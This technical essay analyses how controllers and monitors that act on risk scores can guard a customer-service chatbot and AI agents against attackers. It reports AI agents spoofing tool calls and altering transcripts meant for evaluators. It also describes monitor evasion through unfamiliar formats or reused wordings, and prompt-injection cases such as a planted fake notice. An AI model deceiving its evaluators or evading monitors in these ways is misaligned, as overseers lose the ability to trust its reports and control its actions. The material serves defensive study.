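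Suppose every conversation in a shop contains one of four equally likely hazards, numbered 0 to 3: a false refund claim, a stolen account, an attempt to read other customers' data, or a customer who needs urgent help. Each hazard has its own remedy with the same number, and a wrong remedy leaves a problem. To apply the bound, let the outcome be the hazard's number minus the remedy's, modulo 4, so that 0 means safe. With a fixed remedy, the four outcomes are also equally likely, so ΔH(open) is zero.

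| What the score tells the controller | Information | Least uncertainty left | Most conversations made safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| Whether the hazard is one of 0 and 1 or one of 2 and 3, with a 10% chance of error | 0.53 bits | 1.47 bits | 45% |
| The same, without error | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| Which hazard it is | 2 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

No controller can do better than 50% here with a one-bit score. The second row also shows that adding noise to weaken an attacker takes the same information away from the controller.

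A controller can remove all uncertainty about the outcome without making any conversation safe. If it always chose the remedy numbered one too high, every conversation would end in outcome 3, which is unsafe. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call the ability to limit entropy only a prerequisite for control.

The bound also allows for actions that need no information because they lead to the same outcome from many different states. If the shop ended every conversation at the first message, it would need no scores and no attacker could influence its choice, but it would serve no customers. The controller needs information because the shop wants to treat different customers differently.

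### When trouble grows between actions

The data-rate theorem concerns systems that drift away from their target unless something corrects them, like a broom balanced on a hand. In the simplest case,

next deviation = a × deviation + disturbance − correction,

where a is the factor by which an uncorrected deviation grows at each step. To keep the deviation within bounds, the channel from sensor to controller must carry more than log₂ a bits per step. A system with several quantities has several growth factors, the sizes of its eigenvalues. The channel must then carry more than the sum of log₂ |λ| over the unstable eigenvalues λ, those with a size above 1. With eigenvalues of 3, 1.5 and 0.5, for example, the limit is log₂ 3 + log₂ 1.5, or 2.17 bits.

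If the controller knows that a single quantity's deviation lies in a certain range, one step multiplies the width of that range by *a*, and a message with *M* possible values can divide it by at most *M*. Unless *M* is greater than *a*, the range never shrinks enough to offset the width that new disturbances add.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the smallest sufficient number of values, M, is the first whole number above the growth factor, a. A growth factor of 1.5 requires two values, or one bit. If the deviation doubles at each step, the controller needs three values, or 1.58 bits, because one bit would only cancel the doubling and the disturbances would accumulate.

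Control also gets worse as the channel approaches its limit. If no disturbance is larger than 1, the scheme that Kostina and colleagues describe for bounded disturbances gives these figures:

| Growth factor per step | Long-run bound on the deviation with 1 bit per step | With 2 bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 1.99 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 2 | None | 2.0 |

The theorem assumes that the system is linear, its growth factors are known, and the channel delivers every message without error. The sensor must measure the deviation correctly and encode it as the controller expects. Disturbances must be independent of one another and rarely extreme, which rules out an opponent who chooses them. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that a noisy channel must still have a capacity of at least log₂ a, and that with many kinds of noisy channel,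 very large deviations remain more common than in a well-controlled system. Nonlinear systems are harder still. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), keeping a nonlinear system near a point is a fundamentally different problem from bringing it back from anywhere, whereas the same formula covers both for a linear system.

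The theorem is only an analogy for the shop, because a conversation follows no linear equation and has no obvious growth factor. The analogy suggests that a controller needs more information per score when trouble grows quickly between its actions. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is more general, but applying it here means treating a safe conversation as a low-entropy state, which is also an analogy.

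*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) proves a related limit for AI systems, a minimum capacity for the human feedback that developers use to align models. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) calculated how much memory an AI agent needs to answer questions about who currently has access to what. The minimum depends on the number of permissions to track. Every memory size they tested was far above it, but the models still failed, which shows that a channel can have enough room for the necessary information without containing it. When Qwen2.5-14B had to keep its own record of permissions, its answers were no better than chance after 256 events, although the record used only 171 of the 256 tokens allowed.

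### Useful scores are often exposed scores

A score helps the controller only if it varies with the hazard. If the score depends on text that the attacker writes, the attacker may be able to change the score without changing the hazard. A developer can prevent this by computing the score without that text, but the score then loses any information about the hazard that the text contained.

The conflict is milder when changing the score also limits the attack. Suppose the scorer reads the refund amount from the customer's message, and software never pays more than that amount. An attacker can lower the score from 500 to 20, but will then get at most $20. A fraud score has no such link to the damage, because an attacker can make a false story less suspicious just by rewording it.

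Signals that the attacker does not write, such as the shop's order records, help for a similar reason. A fraudster can still build a good history with real purchases, or steal an account that has one, but both are harder than rewording a message.

The list of tools the chatbot has called is a less independent signal, because the attacker's text influences which tools it calls. However, a fraudster who wants a refund can't avoid the refund call, and the controller can rely on seeing that call as long as the software that executes it also records it. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents spoofed some tool calls and tried to alter transcripts that they expected an evaluator to read.

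ObserverBench tests whether a signal leads to good decisions. One of its tasks shows how much a controller can do without reading the context. An assistant receives 384 pairs of requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files. Both requests in a pair ask for the same operation on the same file, but the user has authorised only one. The controller gets one risk score per request, blocks the riskiest 10% and sends the next 10% for review. The loss is higher for more damaging operations, and unnecessary interventions add to it. Half the requests are unauthorised, which is more than the controller can block or send for review, so even perfect scores leave some loss.

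| Basis of the risk score | Average loss | Share of the risk missed |
|---|---|---|
| None (allow every request) | 5.01 | 100% |
| The requested operation only | 3.18 | 62.3% |
| A violation detector that reads Qwen2.5-7B's internal state | 3.33 | 66.5% |
| The same detector, multiplied by the operation's severity | 2.16 | 42.9% |
| A violation detector that reads the prompt text, multiplied by severity | 2.03 | 40.5% |
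| Qwen's own preference for "block" over "allow", multiplied by severity | 1.74 | 34.7% |
| The correct answer and its cost | 1.74 | 34.6% |

A score based only on the operation can't distinguish which request in a pair lacks permission. It still achieved 56% of the possible reduction in loss, because it directed interventions at the most damaging operations. It also interfered with harmless requests, preserving 90% of their value, while the other scores preserved all of it. Reading the permission improved the decisions, but an attacker who could write a false permission into the prompt could undo that improvement. Erramilli's task does not test this because it treats every input as trusted.

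The detector in the third row separated violations from harmless requests perfectly, yet it led to a higher loss than the operation alone. It did not distinguish unauthorised deletions from unauthorised reads, so the controller used scarce interventions on reads, which are less harmful. Its scale also shifted with the format of the request. Deletions in familiar formats received 63.2% of the interventions, while an equal number of deletions in XML, a format absent from the detector's training data, received 18.4%. An attacker could choose a format to evade the detector, although nobody did so here.

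### How well one number works against fixed attacks

The best single score in that task nearly matched the correct answers, so the narrow channel was not what held the others back. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion about scores over time. In their system, which has become known as CRC Monitor, a separate model called a verifier scores a language model's output after each step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. They compared it with e-valuator, a more complex monitor that analyses the whole series of scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives these figures for a permitted false-alarm rate of 20%:

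| Test | Unsafe or incorrect outputs caught by CRC Monitor and e-valuator | Average share of the output complete at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80%, 80% | 35%, 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75%, 76% | 40%, 49% |
| FineHarm (harmful single replies) | 99.5%, 99.5% | 14%, 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming (conversations) | 32%, 54% | 26%, 55% |

One score was nearly as good as a series in three of the four tests. The exception is the test closest to the shop's problem. It consists of conversations in which people tried over several turns to get harmful answers, though they were trying to manipulate the model rather than the monitor.

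The monitor's performance depended more on what its score measured than on how many scores it used. For Mistral's mathematical reasoning, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's score with the model's confidence in its least certain token, which can be computed without a verifier. At a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, the share of errors caught fell from over 90% to around 50%, although the monitor still received one number per step.

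ObserverBench's second task uses scores to decide which computer programs to audit. Some of the programs contain a working backdoor, hidden code that lets an attacker misuse them. In the main test, 1% of the programs had a backdoor, about 15 in each simulated batch. The controller could audit 2% of all programs, enough to catch every backdoor if the scores were perfect. The table gives the average number missed.

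| Basis of the suspicion score | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal state while judging the code | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Its internal state while only reading the code | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Words and characters in the problem and code (no language model) | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| The model's answer to a basic request for a score | 11.9 | 14.9 | 12.2 |

A single number was again enough to catch most backdoors, but only from the right source, and the best source differed between models. The simplest design, asking a model for a score, missed most of them. As in the shop, the attacker writes the text being scored, but the programs in this task were fixed in advance. Erramilli warns that a signal that works on fixed attacks may fail once attackers learn a monitor uses it.

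### What CRC Monitor guarantees

Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold by conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits the average rate of a chosen kind of error. To limit false alarms, they take n safe outputs with known labels and find the highest threshold for which

(false alarms among the n outputs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted rate. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 20%, the threshold may produce at most 19 false alarms. A new safe output is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by their lowest score, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 20 and sets off an alarm is 20%.

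This is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small, preset fraction of sets, and requires a more cautious threshold.

The same method can limit missed detections, which matter more to the shop. The developer would take 99 fraudulent conversations and find the lowest threshold that misses at most 19. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitor for language models with a guarantee of this kind. The guarantee comes with more false alarms.

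Both guarantees require the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability. A fraudster who reacts to the monitor breaks this assumption. If the fraudster finds a wording that passes, perhaps one like the 19 that the monitor missed, and uses it every time, the monitor will miss all of these frauds even though the developer's calculation was correct. Fresh calibration data would help only until the fraudster changed the wording again.

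The limit on false alarms is more robust because it concerns only safe conversations. It still holds for honest customers if they keep writing as they did before, whatever the fraudsters do.

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor inherits the verifier's weaknesses, including its vulnerability to attack, and suggest combining several signals. As with redundant scorers, combining them helps only if a single message can't distort all the signals.

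### Guardrails that read everything

Some researchers have instead given the safety component as much information as possible. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that blocking an action is not always safe, for example when a car is heading for an obstacle. They train a small language model as a guardrail, using the consequences of actions, such as collisions or overspending. It predicts whether an agent's proposed action will lead to a failure later and, if so, replaces it with a safer one. They report that in simulated driving and shopping, it prevented such failures more reliably than guardrails that only flag and block, without making the agents worse at their tasks.

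In the driving test, the guardrail represents a written description of the road as 370 lists of 1,024 numbers, nearly 380,000 numbers in total. It chooses among only three steering commands, which takes at most 1.58 bits. A scorer could read the same description and send the right command through a very narrow channel, but the scorer would then be making the decision, and an attacker who could mislead it would control the steering.

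## Which guarantees hold, and on what conditions

A developer can offer four guarantees about the controller that hold even if an attacker misleads the scorer. Each guarantee depends on conditions, and an attacker will look for a case where one of those conditions fails.

As before, s is the controller's state and z the latest scores. The action that the controller takes is g(s, z).

### The action is always on the list

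Proposition 1. If the controller can output only actions from a fixed list, and software responds to any invalid score with a default action from the same list, then any action taken will be on the list, whatever text the attacker writes.

Proof. The text can affect the controller only through the scores. If the scores are valid, the action is g(s, z), which is on the list because g has no other outputs. If they are invalid, the action is the default.

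The proof does not depend on the scorer, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker controls every score. A developer who uses a language model as the controller can get the same guarantee by having software substitute the default for any answer not on the list.

The guarantee covers the choice of action but not its details. Suppose the shop's controller passes a customer to a staff member with a model-written summary of the conversation. The action is on the list, but the attacker can influence the summary, which might persuade the staff member to grant the refund.

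An action can also go wrong when the system carries it out. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on the computer-use agent that Foerster and colleagues built. The task was to upvote a particular post on a simulated forum. The agent's program correctly included a step to find and click that post's upvote button, and a quarantined model then looked for the button on the screen. Choudhary and colleagues planted a fake moderator notice that said the voting buttons had moved and gave false coordinates. In four of five runs, the agent followed its program exactly but downvoted a different post.

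The shop therefore needs trusted code to carry out each action, and that code must not let the attacker supply any detail that matters, such as which conversation loses the refund tool.

### Testing every score in every state

Proposition 2. Suppose the controller has no randomness, N possible score values and K possible states. A developer can check any property of a single turn by running N × K cases. If the starting state has some property, and no case leads from a state with that property to a state without it, the property holds throughout conversations of any length.

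The same scores in the same state always produce the same action and next state, so every turn of every conversation matches one of the tested cases. The starting state has the property and no turn can remove it, so the property holds throughout every conversation.

Suppose the shop's controller stores a running total from 0 to 9 and whether it has withdrawn the refund tool, which gives it 20 possible states. With 121 possible pairs of scores, there are 2,420 cases, and a computer can run them all in a fraction of a second. To show that the controller never restores a withdrawn tool, the developer only needs to run the 1,210 cases that start with the tool withdrawn and check that it stays withdrawn. Testing every ten-turn conversation would be infeasible, because there are 121¹⁰ possible series of scores, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

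Adapting to the controller's replies doesn't help an attacker break such a property, because the test has already covered every score the attacker could get next. Choudhary and colleagues also use induction over the steps of a run to extend a guarantee about their own agent from single steps to whole runs.

The test doesn't check whether the scores are accurate. If a fraudster's message scores 0 for both hostility and fraud, the controller correctly follows its rule and leaves the conversation alone, and all 2,420 cases still pass. The test also can't detect a fault that occurs before the scores reach the controller. When the test software for Gubernaut failed to pass valence to the controller, the controller responded correctly to the values it received, so a complete test of the controller alone would have missed the fault.

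The conditions fail if something outside the listed states affects what happens. If the shop made its threshold depend on the hour, the developer would have to test 58,080 cases instead of 2,420. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a more serious gap in CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that checks the data going into and out of each step. CaMeL runs its checks inside a program, but a loop outside the checks restarts that program after an error. Whether a check blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a run can reveal one bit of it. One bit per run might be tolerable, but the loop can repeat the attempt until it has revealed the whole secret. Starting new chats with the shop creates a similar loop if the controller's state does not carry over.

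Gubernaut's controller has no randomness either, but its three state variables take fractional values, which Sharma rescales to add up to 1. Rounded to two decimals, they would have 5,151 combinations. Multiplying by the 2,050,401 combinations of scores counted earlier gives about 10.6 billion cases, even without the countdown for the recovery posture. A computer could run that many, but the controller itself would have to round its values to two decimals, or the developer would be testing a different system.

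### When the attacker knows the random draws

A controller may also involve chance. Suppose the shop's controller is a language model that, on rare occasions, leaves the refund tool in place when its instructions require withdrawing it. The developer can then only limit the probability of failure.

Proposition 3. Suppose that for each fixed score value, the system's random draws lead to failure with probability at most p. If an attacker chooses among N values after learning the draws, the probability of failure is at most Np.

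Proof. For each score value z, let B(z) be the set of draws for which z leads to failure. The attacker can cause a failure only if the draw belongs to at least one of these sets. The probability of that is at most the sum of the sets' probabilities, which is at most Np.

This last step is the union bound. With N = 121 and p = one in a million, the limit is 0.000121, or about 1 in 8,264.

If the attacker chooses a score independently of the draws, the probability of failure is at most p. Knowing which score the attacker chose then gives no information about the draws, so the probability of failure for that score is still at most p, and so is the average over the attacker's possible choices. This bound holds even if the attacker knows which score fails most often.

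Suppose the system draws a random number from one to a million, and each of the 121 pairs of scores fails on a different number. An attacker who must choose a pair before the draw has a one in a million chance of success, but one who sees the number first has a 121 in a million chance. Np is a worst case, because seeing the number would not help if all the pairs failed on the same one.

An attacker might learn the draws because the random number generator is predictable. The shop might also have fixed the draws in advance to make the model's answers repeatable, and an attacker could then find the bad pairs by trial and error.

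The argument comes from statistics. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied analysts who choose their next analysis after seeing results from the same data, and may therefore mistake a quirk of the dataset for a real pattern. Suppose each fixed analysis misleads with probability at most β over the random choice of dataset. If the analyst picks one of |Y| analyses after seeing the data, the probability of a misleading result is at most |Y|β. In the shop, the random draws correspond to the dataset, and the attacker's choice of scores corresponds to the analyst's choice of analysis. Dwork and colleagues call this a description-length argument, because a choice that takes k bits to describe has at most 2ᵏ possible values.

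For this kind of failure, the number of bits does measure the danger, because each extra bit on the score channel doubles the bound. With Gubernaut's 2,050,401 combinations and the same p, Np is more than 2, so the bound is useless.

The bound weakens in the same way as conversations get longer, because Dwork and colleagues' method multiplies the numbers of possible results from successive steps. Suppose every fixed series of scores fails with probability at most one in a million. An attacker who knows the draws and chooses scores for two turns can pick from 14,641 series, so the bound on the probability of failure rises to about 1.5%. With three turns it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

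The bound is much tighter if the attacker learns about the draws only from the controller's replies. Each reply is one of four actions, so three replies can occur in at most 64 combinations. Any fixed plan for responding to them can therefore lead to at most 64 different series of scores over four turns, and the bound is 64p.

Mutual information should not replace a count here because it is an average, and as Dwork and colleagues point out, it can be low even if the choice depends heavily on the data in rare cases. By their formula, one bit of mutual information can raise an event's probability from one in a million to as much as 2.5%. Their alternative, max-information, is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the choice can raise the probability of any dataset. One bit of max-information can at most double the event's probability, to two in a million.

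The limit on p is the condition that fails most easily. It may hold if failure means that the controller departs from its rule. But if failure means a refund to a fraudster, p may be close to 1 when hostility and fraud both score 0, because that pair of scores leaves the tool in place every time. The proposition covers accidents within the system but not false scores. Even for accidents and a single pair of scores, it takes about three million trials without a failure to support a figure of one in a million with 95% confidence.

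### Scores that can only add restrictions

One-way authority is a rule that lets untrusted text add restrictions but never remove them. The developer first sets a baseline from trusted information alone, such as the shop's policy and whether the customer has logged in.

Proposition 4. Let B be the set of baseline restrictions and R(z) the set of restrictions triggered by the scores z. If software always enforces every restriction in either set, then no text can reduce protection below the baseline.

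Proof. Software enforces the union of B and R(z), which contains B for every z.

For a refund limit, the equivalent rule applies the lower of two limits, one from the baseline and one from the scores. The table compares this rule with one that lets good scores raise the limit.

| Rule | Most a fraudster with falsely low scores can get | Most an honest customer with falsely high scores can get |
|---|---|---|
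| The baseline limit is $50, and scores can only lower it | $50 | $0 |
| The limit starts at $50, low scores raise it to $500, and high scores lower it to $0 | $500 | $0 |

The one-way rule cuts the worst-case loss from $500 to $50, but it has three drawbacks. An attacker who can influence the text about someone else, for instance by sending the shop false complaints, can still cause a needless restriction. A fraudster with falsely low scores can still keep the extra protection from switching on, so the baseline alone has to be acceptable to the shop. An honest customer with a $200 claim always has to wait for staff, because nothing in the message can raise the limit.

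*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) proves a related result about agents. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent has relative integrity if everything an attacker can make it do is something the reference could also do, perhaps after reading a different text. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. If text in the invoice makes the agent send a second payment to the attacker, the agent lacks relative integrity, because no invoice would make the reference pay twice. Relative integrity still allows an attacker to redirect the payment by changing the payee on the invoice, because the reference would also pay whoever the invoice named.

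A defence that only removes possible behaviours, such as withdrawing the refund tool, can't break relative integrity. This guarantee doesn't cover passing the customer to a member of staff, because that adds something the chatbot alone could not do. Dongol leaves availability out of the definition because the reference itself may refuse service, so the result does not rule out needless restriction.

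Other systems build one-way authority into an agent's permissions. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) labels an agent's working context with the people who may receive its data and a level of trust. Whenever the agent takes in new data, which has its own label, software keeps only the people both labels allow and the lower of the two trust levels. If the agent may write to Ann, Bob and Carol and then reads a suspicious document meant for Ann and Bob, it can no longer write to Carol, and its context becomes suspicious. With three people and two levels of trust, the label can tighten at most four times. According to *The Same Zero* (2026), Progent, another system for restricting agents, uses an automated logic checker to decide whether each policy update narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Narrower policies take effect automatically, but wider ones need approval.

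The drawback is serious for an agent with a long task. Kravchenko and colleagues note that reading one untrusted document can block all the agent's remaining work, and that no further reading can undo this. Their remedies include getting approval from outside the model for one exact action, and using a temporary copy of the conversation to read the document and return an answer from a fixed set. That answer may still be false, so a developer who wants to treat it as trusted has to do so explicitly.

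One-way authority fails if an apparent restriction gives the attacker another route. For example, an attacker may welcome being passed to the shop's staff if they can approve refunds of up to $2,000. One-way authority also fails if a new action replaces the baseline instead of adding to it. Gubernaut's recovery posture, which an attacker can reach in two messages, replaces the default instruction. If the model is less careful in recovery than by default, untrusted text has reduced protection below the baseline.

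The controller may lift a restriction that the scores added, as long as the baseline stays in force. Whether it should depends on whether the danger has passed. Dongol's earlier proof that a monitor can block injected requests requires the monitor to start denying such requests whenever the agent reads untrusted text, and to continue until a new session empties the agent's context. A run of friendly messages would not be enough reason to stop, because the model can still read the untrusted text.

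### Two rules for endorsement

Many tasks need more than one-way authority. The developer has to endorse untrusted data before it can widen what a system may do or determine where money goes. FIDES would endorse a piece of data because it can take only a few values. Two systems from 2026 restrict endorsement in other ways.

Garby and colleagues define the LLMbda calculus, a programming language for AI agents that attaches a label to every value. Anything the program computes from an untrusted value, or decides because of one, is also untrusted. An endorse command removes the untrusted label, but has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the command.

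This protection has a loophole. Suppose the shop's program endorses the verdict "this story is plausible" and then, if the verdict is true, endorses the bank account number in the customer's message. The first endorsement makes the verdict trusted, so the protection doesn't block the second. An attacker who can get a favourable verdict, which is a single bit, can therefore choose the account that receives the refund.

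Garby and colleagues' "robust endorsement" closes the loophole by adding a mark to the label. The first endorsement marks the verdict as endorsed, and the mark spreads to everything that depends on the verdict. Before any endorsement, the program checks for the mark and stops if it finds it, so the bank account number stays untrusted. The language also prevents code written by a model from using the ordinary endorse command.

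Garby and colleagues do not yet have a precise definition of what this rule guarantees, partly because two programs can give the same result while only one of them breaks the rule. One program endorses a first value and uses it to decide whether to endorse a second. The other makes the same decision with the untrusted value and endorses only the result. Any definition based on final results would treat them alike, even though only the first lets the attacker control whether an endorsement happens.

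Garby and colleagues' agent never needed to endorse a value twice in the banking tasks of AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test FIDES, so they conclude that the rule would have blocked nothing. The rule would not have verified any account number either. They accept that the user takes this risk by asking the agent to pay the bill in a file. A rule that allowed endorsement only of values from a short list would have blocked the account numbers, and therefore the payments. With Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without, which suggests that endorsement made it more useful, though the sample is too small to be sure.

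Secure-CUA, the computer-use agent that Choudhary and colleagues built, follows a stricter rule. It treats everything derived from untrusted content as untrusted, however the system has processed it. An answer therefore never becomes trusted just because a model has summarised it or software has checked its type. The agent can use it only in ways it fixed before anything read the untrusted content:

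1. Software covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders.
2. A planning model looks at the covered screen and writes a short program for the next action. The program specifies which questions to ask about the hidden content, what type each answer must have, and how the answers may affect the action.
3. An isolated model answers the questions, and an interpreter runs the program.
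4. Another model finds the right place on the covered screen, and software then carries out the action.

The planning model never sees the answers, so if the task is to copy a review into a product's description, the review can supply the text but can't change which field receives it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that restricting the type of an answer is not enough if the answer goes back to a planning model, because nothing controls how the model will use it. A language model that received the shop's two scores would have this problem, but the shop's threshold code avoids it because its developer decided how to use every score before any customer wrote a message.

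The rule does not ensure that the answers are true. Under Choudhary and colleagues' definition, a wrong answer is acceptable if it affects the action only in the permitted way, so Secure-CUA does not protect the shop from a false fraud score.

Their guarantee also depends on correct labels. They wrote the rules for identifying untrusted content by hand, from 18 entries for the forum to 123 for a shop's administration pages, and one missing entry could expose the planning model to that content. Even when the rules are complete, a placeholder may show the planning model the approximate length of the hidden text. An attacker who writes a review can choose that length, though this would be hard to exploit.

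Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of 400 web tasks on average, compared with 55.1% for an agent without the protection and 13.2% for Foerster and colleagues' design. These runs contained no attacks, so they are evidence only that the agent remains useful under the rule. The case for Secure-CUA's security depends on the proof and its assumptions.

### The path around the controller

All four guarantees cover only the controller's action. The regulated model still receives the attacker's message, and if the action is an instruction to that model, the message may cause the model to do something else.

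Sharma calls this exposure "irreducible" because the model has to read a message to answer it, but argues that Gubernaut's design makes an attack on the posture measurable and bounded.

The attack is measurable because the system logs the scores, the controller's state, the posture and the reply at every turn. A reader can see from the log that the controller set a calm posture and the model wrote a hostile reply. However, this mismatch appears only after the model has written the reply, and someone has to judge whether the reply followed the posture. If a language model judged this, it would be reading text that the attacker had influenced.

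Sharma calls the attack bounded because the posture also limits the temperature setting, which no message can change. This bound is weak, in part because GPT-5.5 did not accept a temperature setting in the experiment, so its posture consisted only of the instruction. On other models, a low temperature makes replies less random but does not determine whose instructions the model follows, so a model that an attacker has already persuaded may misbehave more consistently.

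The main experiment did not test messages engineered to make the model defy its posture, so Sharma describes compliance as "supported, not proven" and plans a separate test of them. Sharma will finalize the protocol before running the test, as in the main experiment. The comparison with a constant instruction to stay calm and the replacement of the Claude scorer will come first.

A developer does not have to rely on the model to comply with a restriction that software can enforce. Kravchenko and colleagues assume that an attacker can make the model request any action, and they check each request outside the model. Withdrawing the shop's refund tool also enforces a restriction outside the model.

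Software can't enforce careful wording as easily, and words alone can do harm, as when the car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1. The shop could run each reply through a second scorer and withhold any that scores badly. But the attacker's message influences the reply, so the second scorer would also be reading untrusted text.
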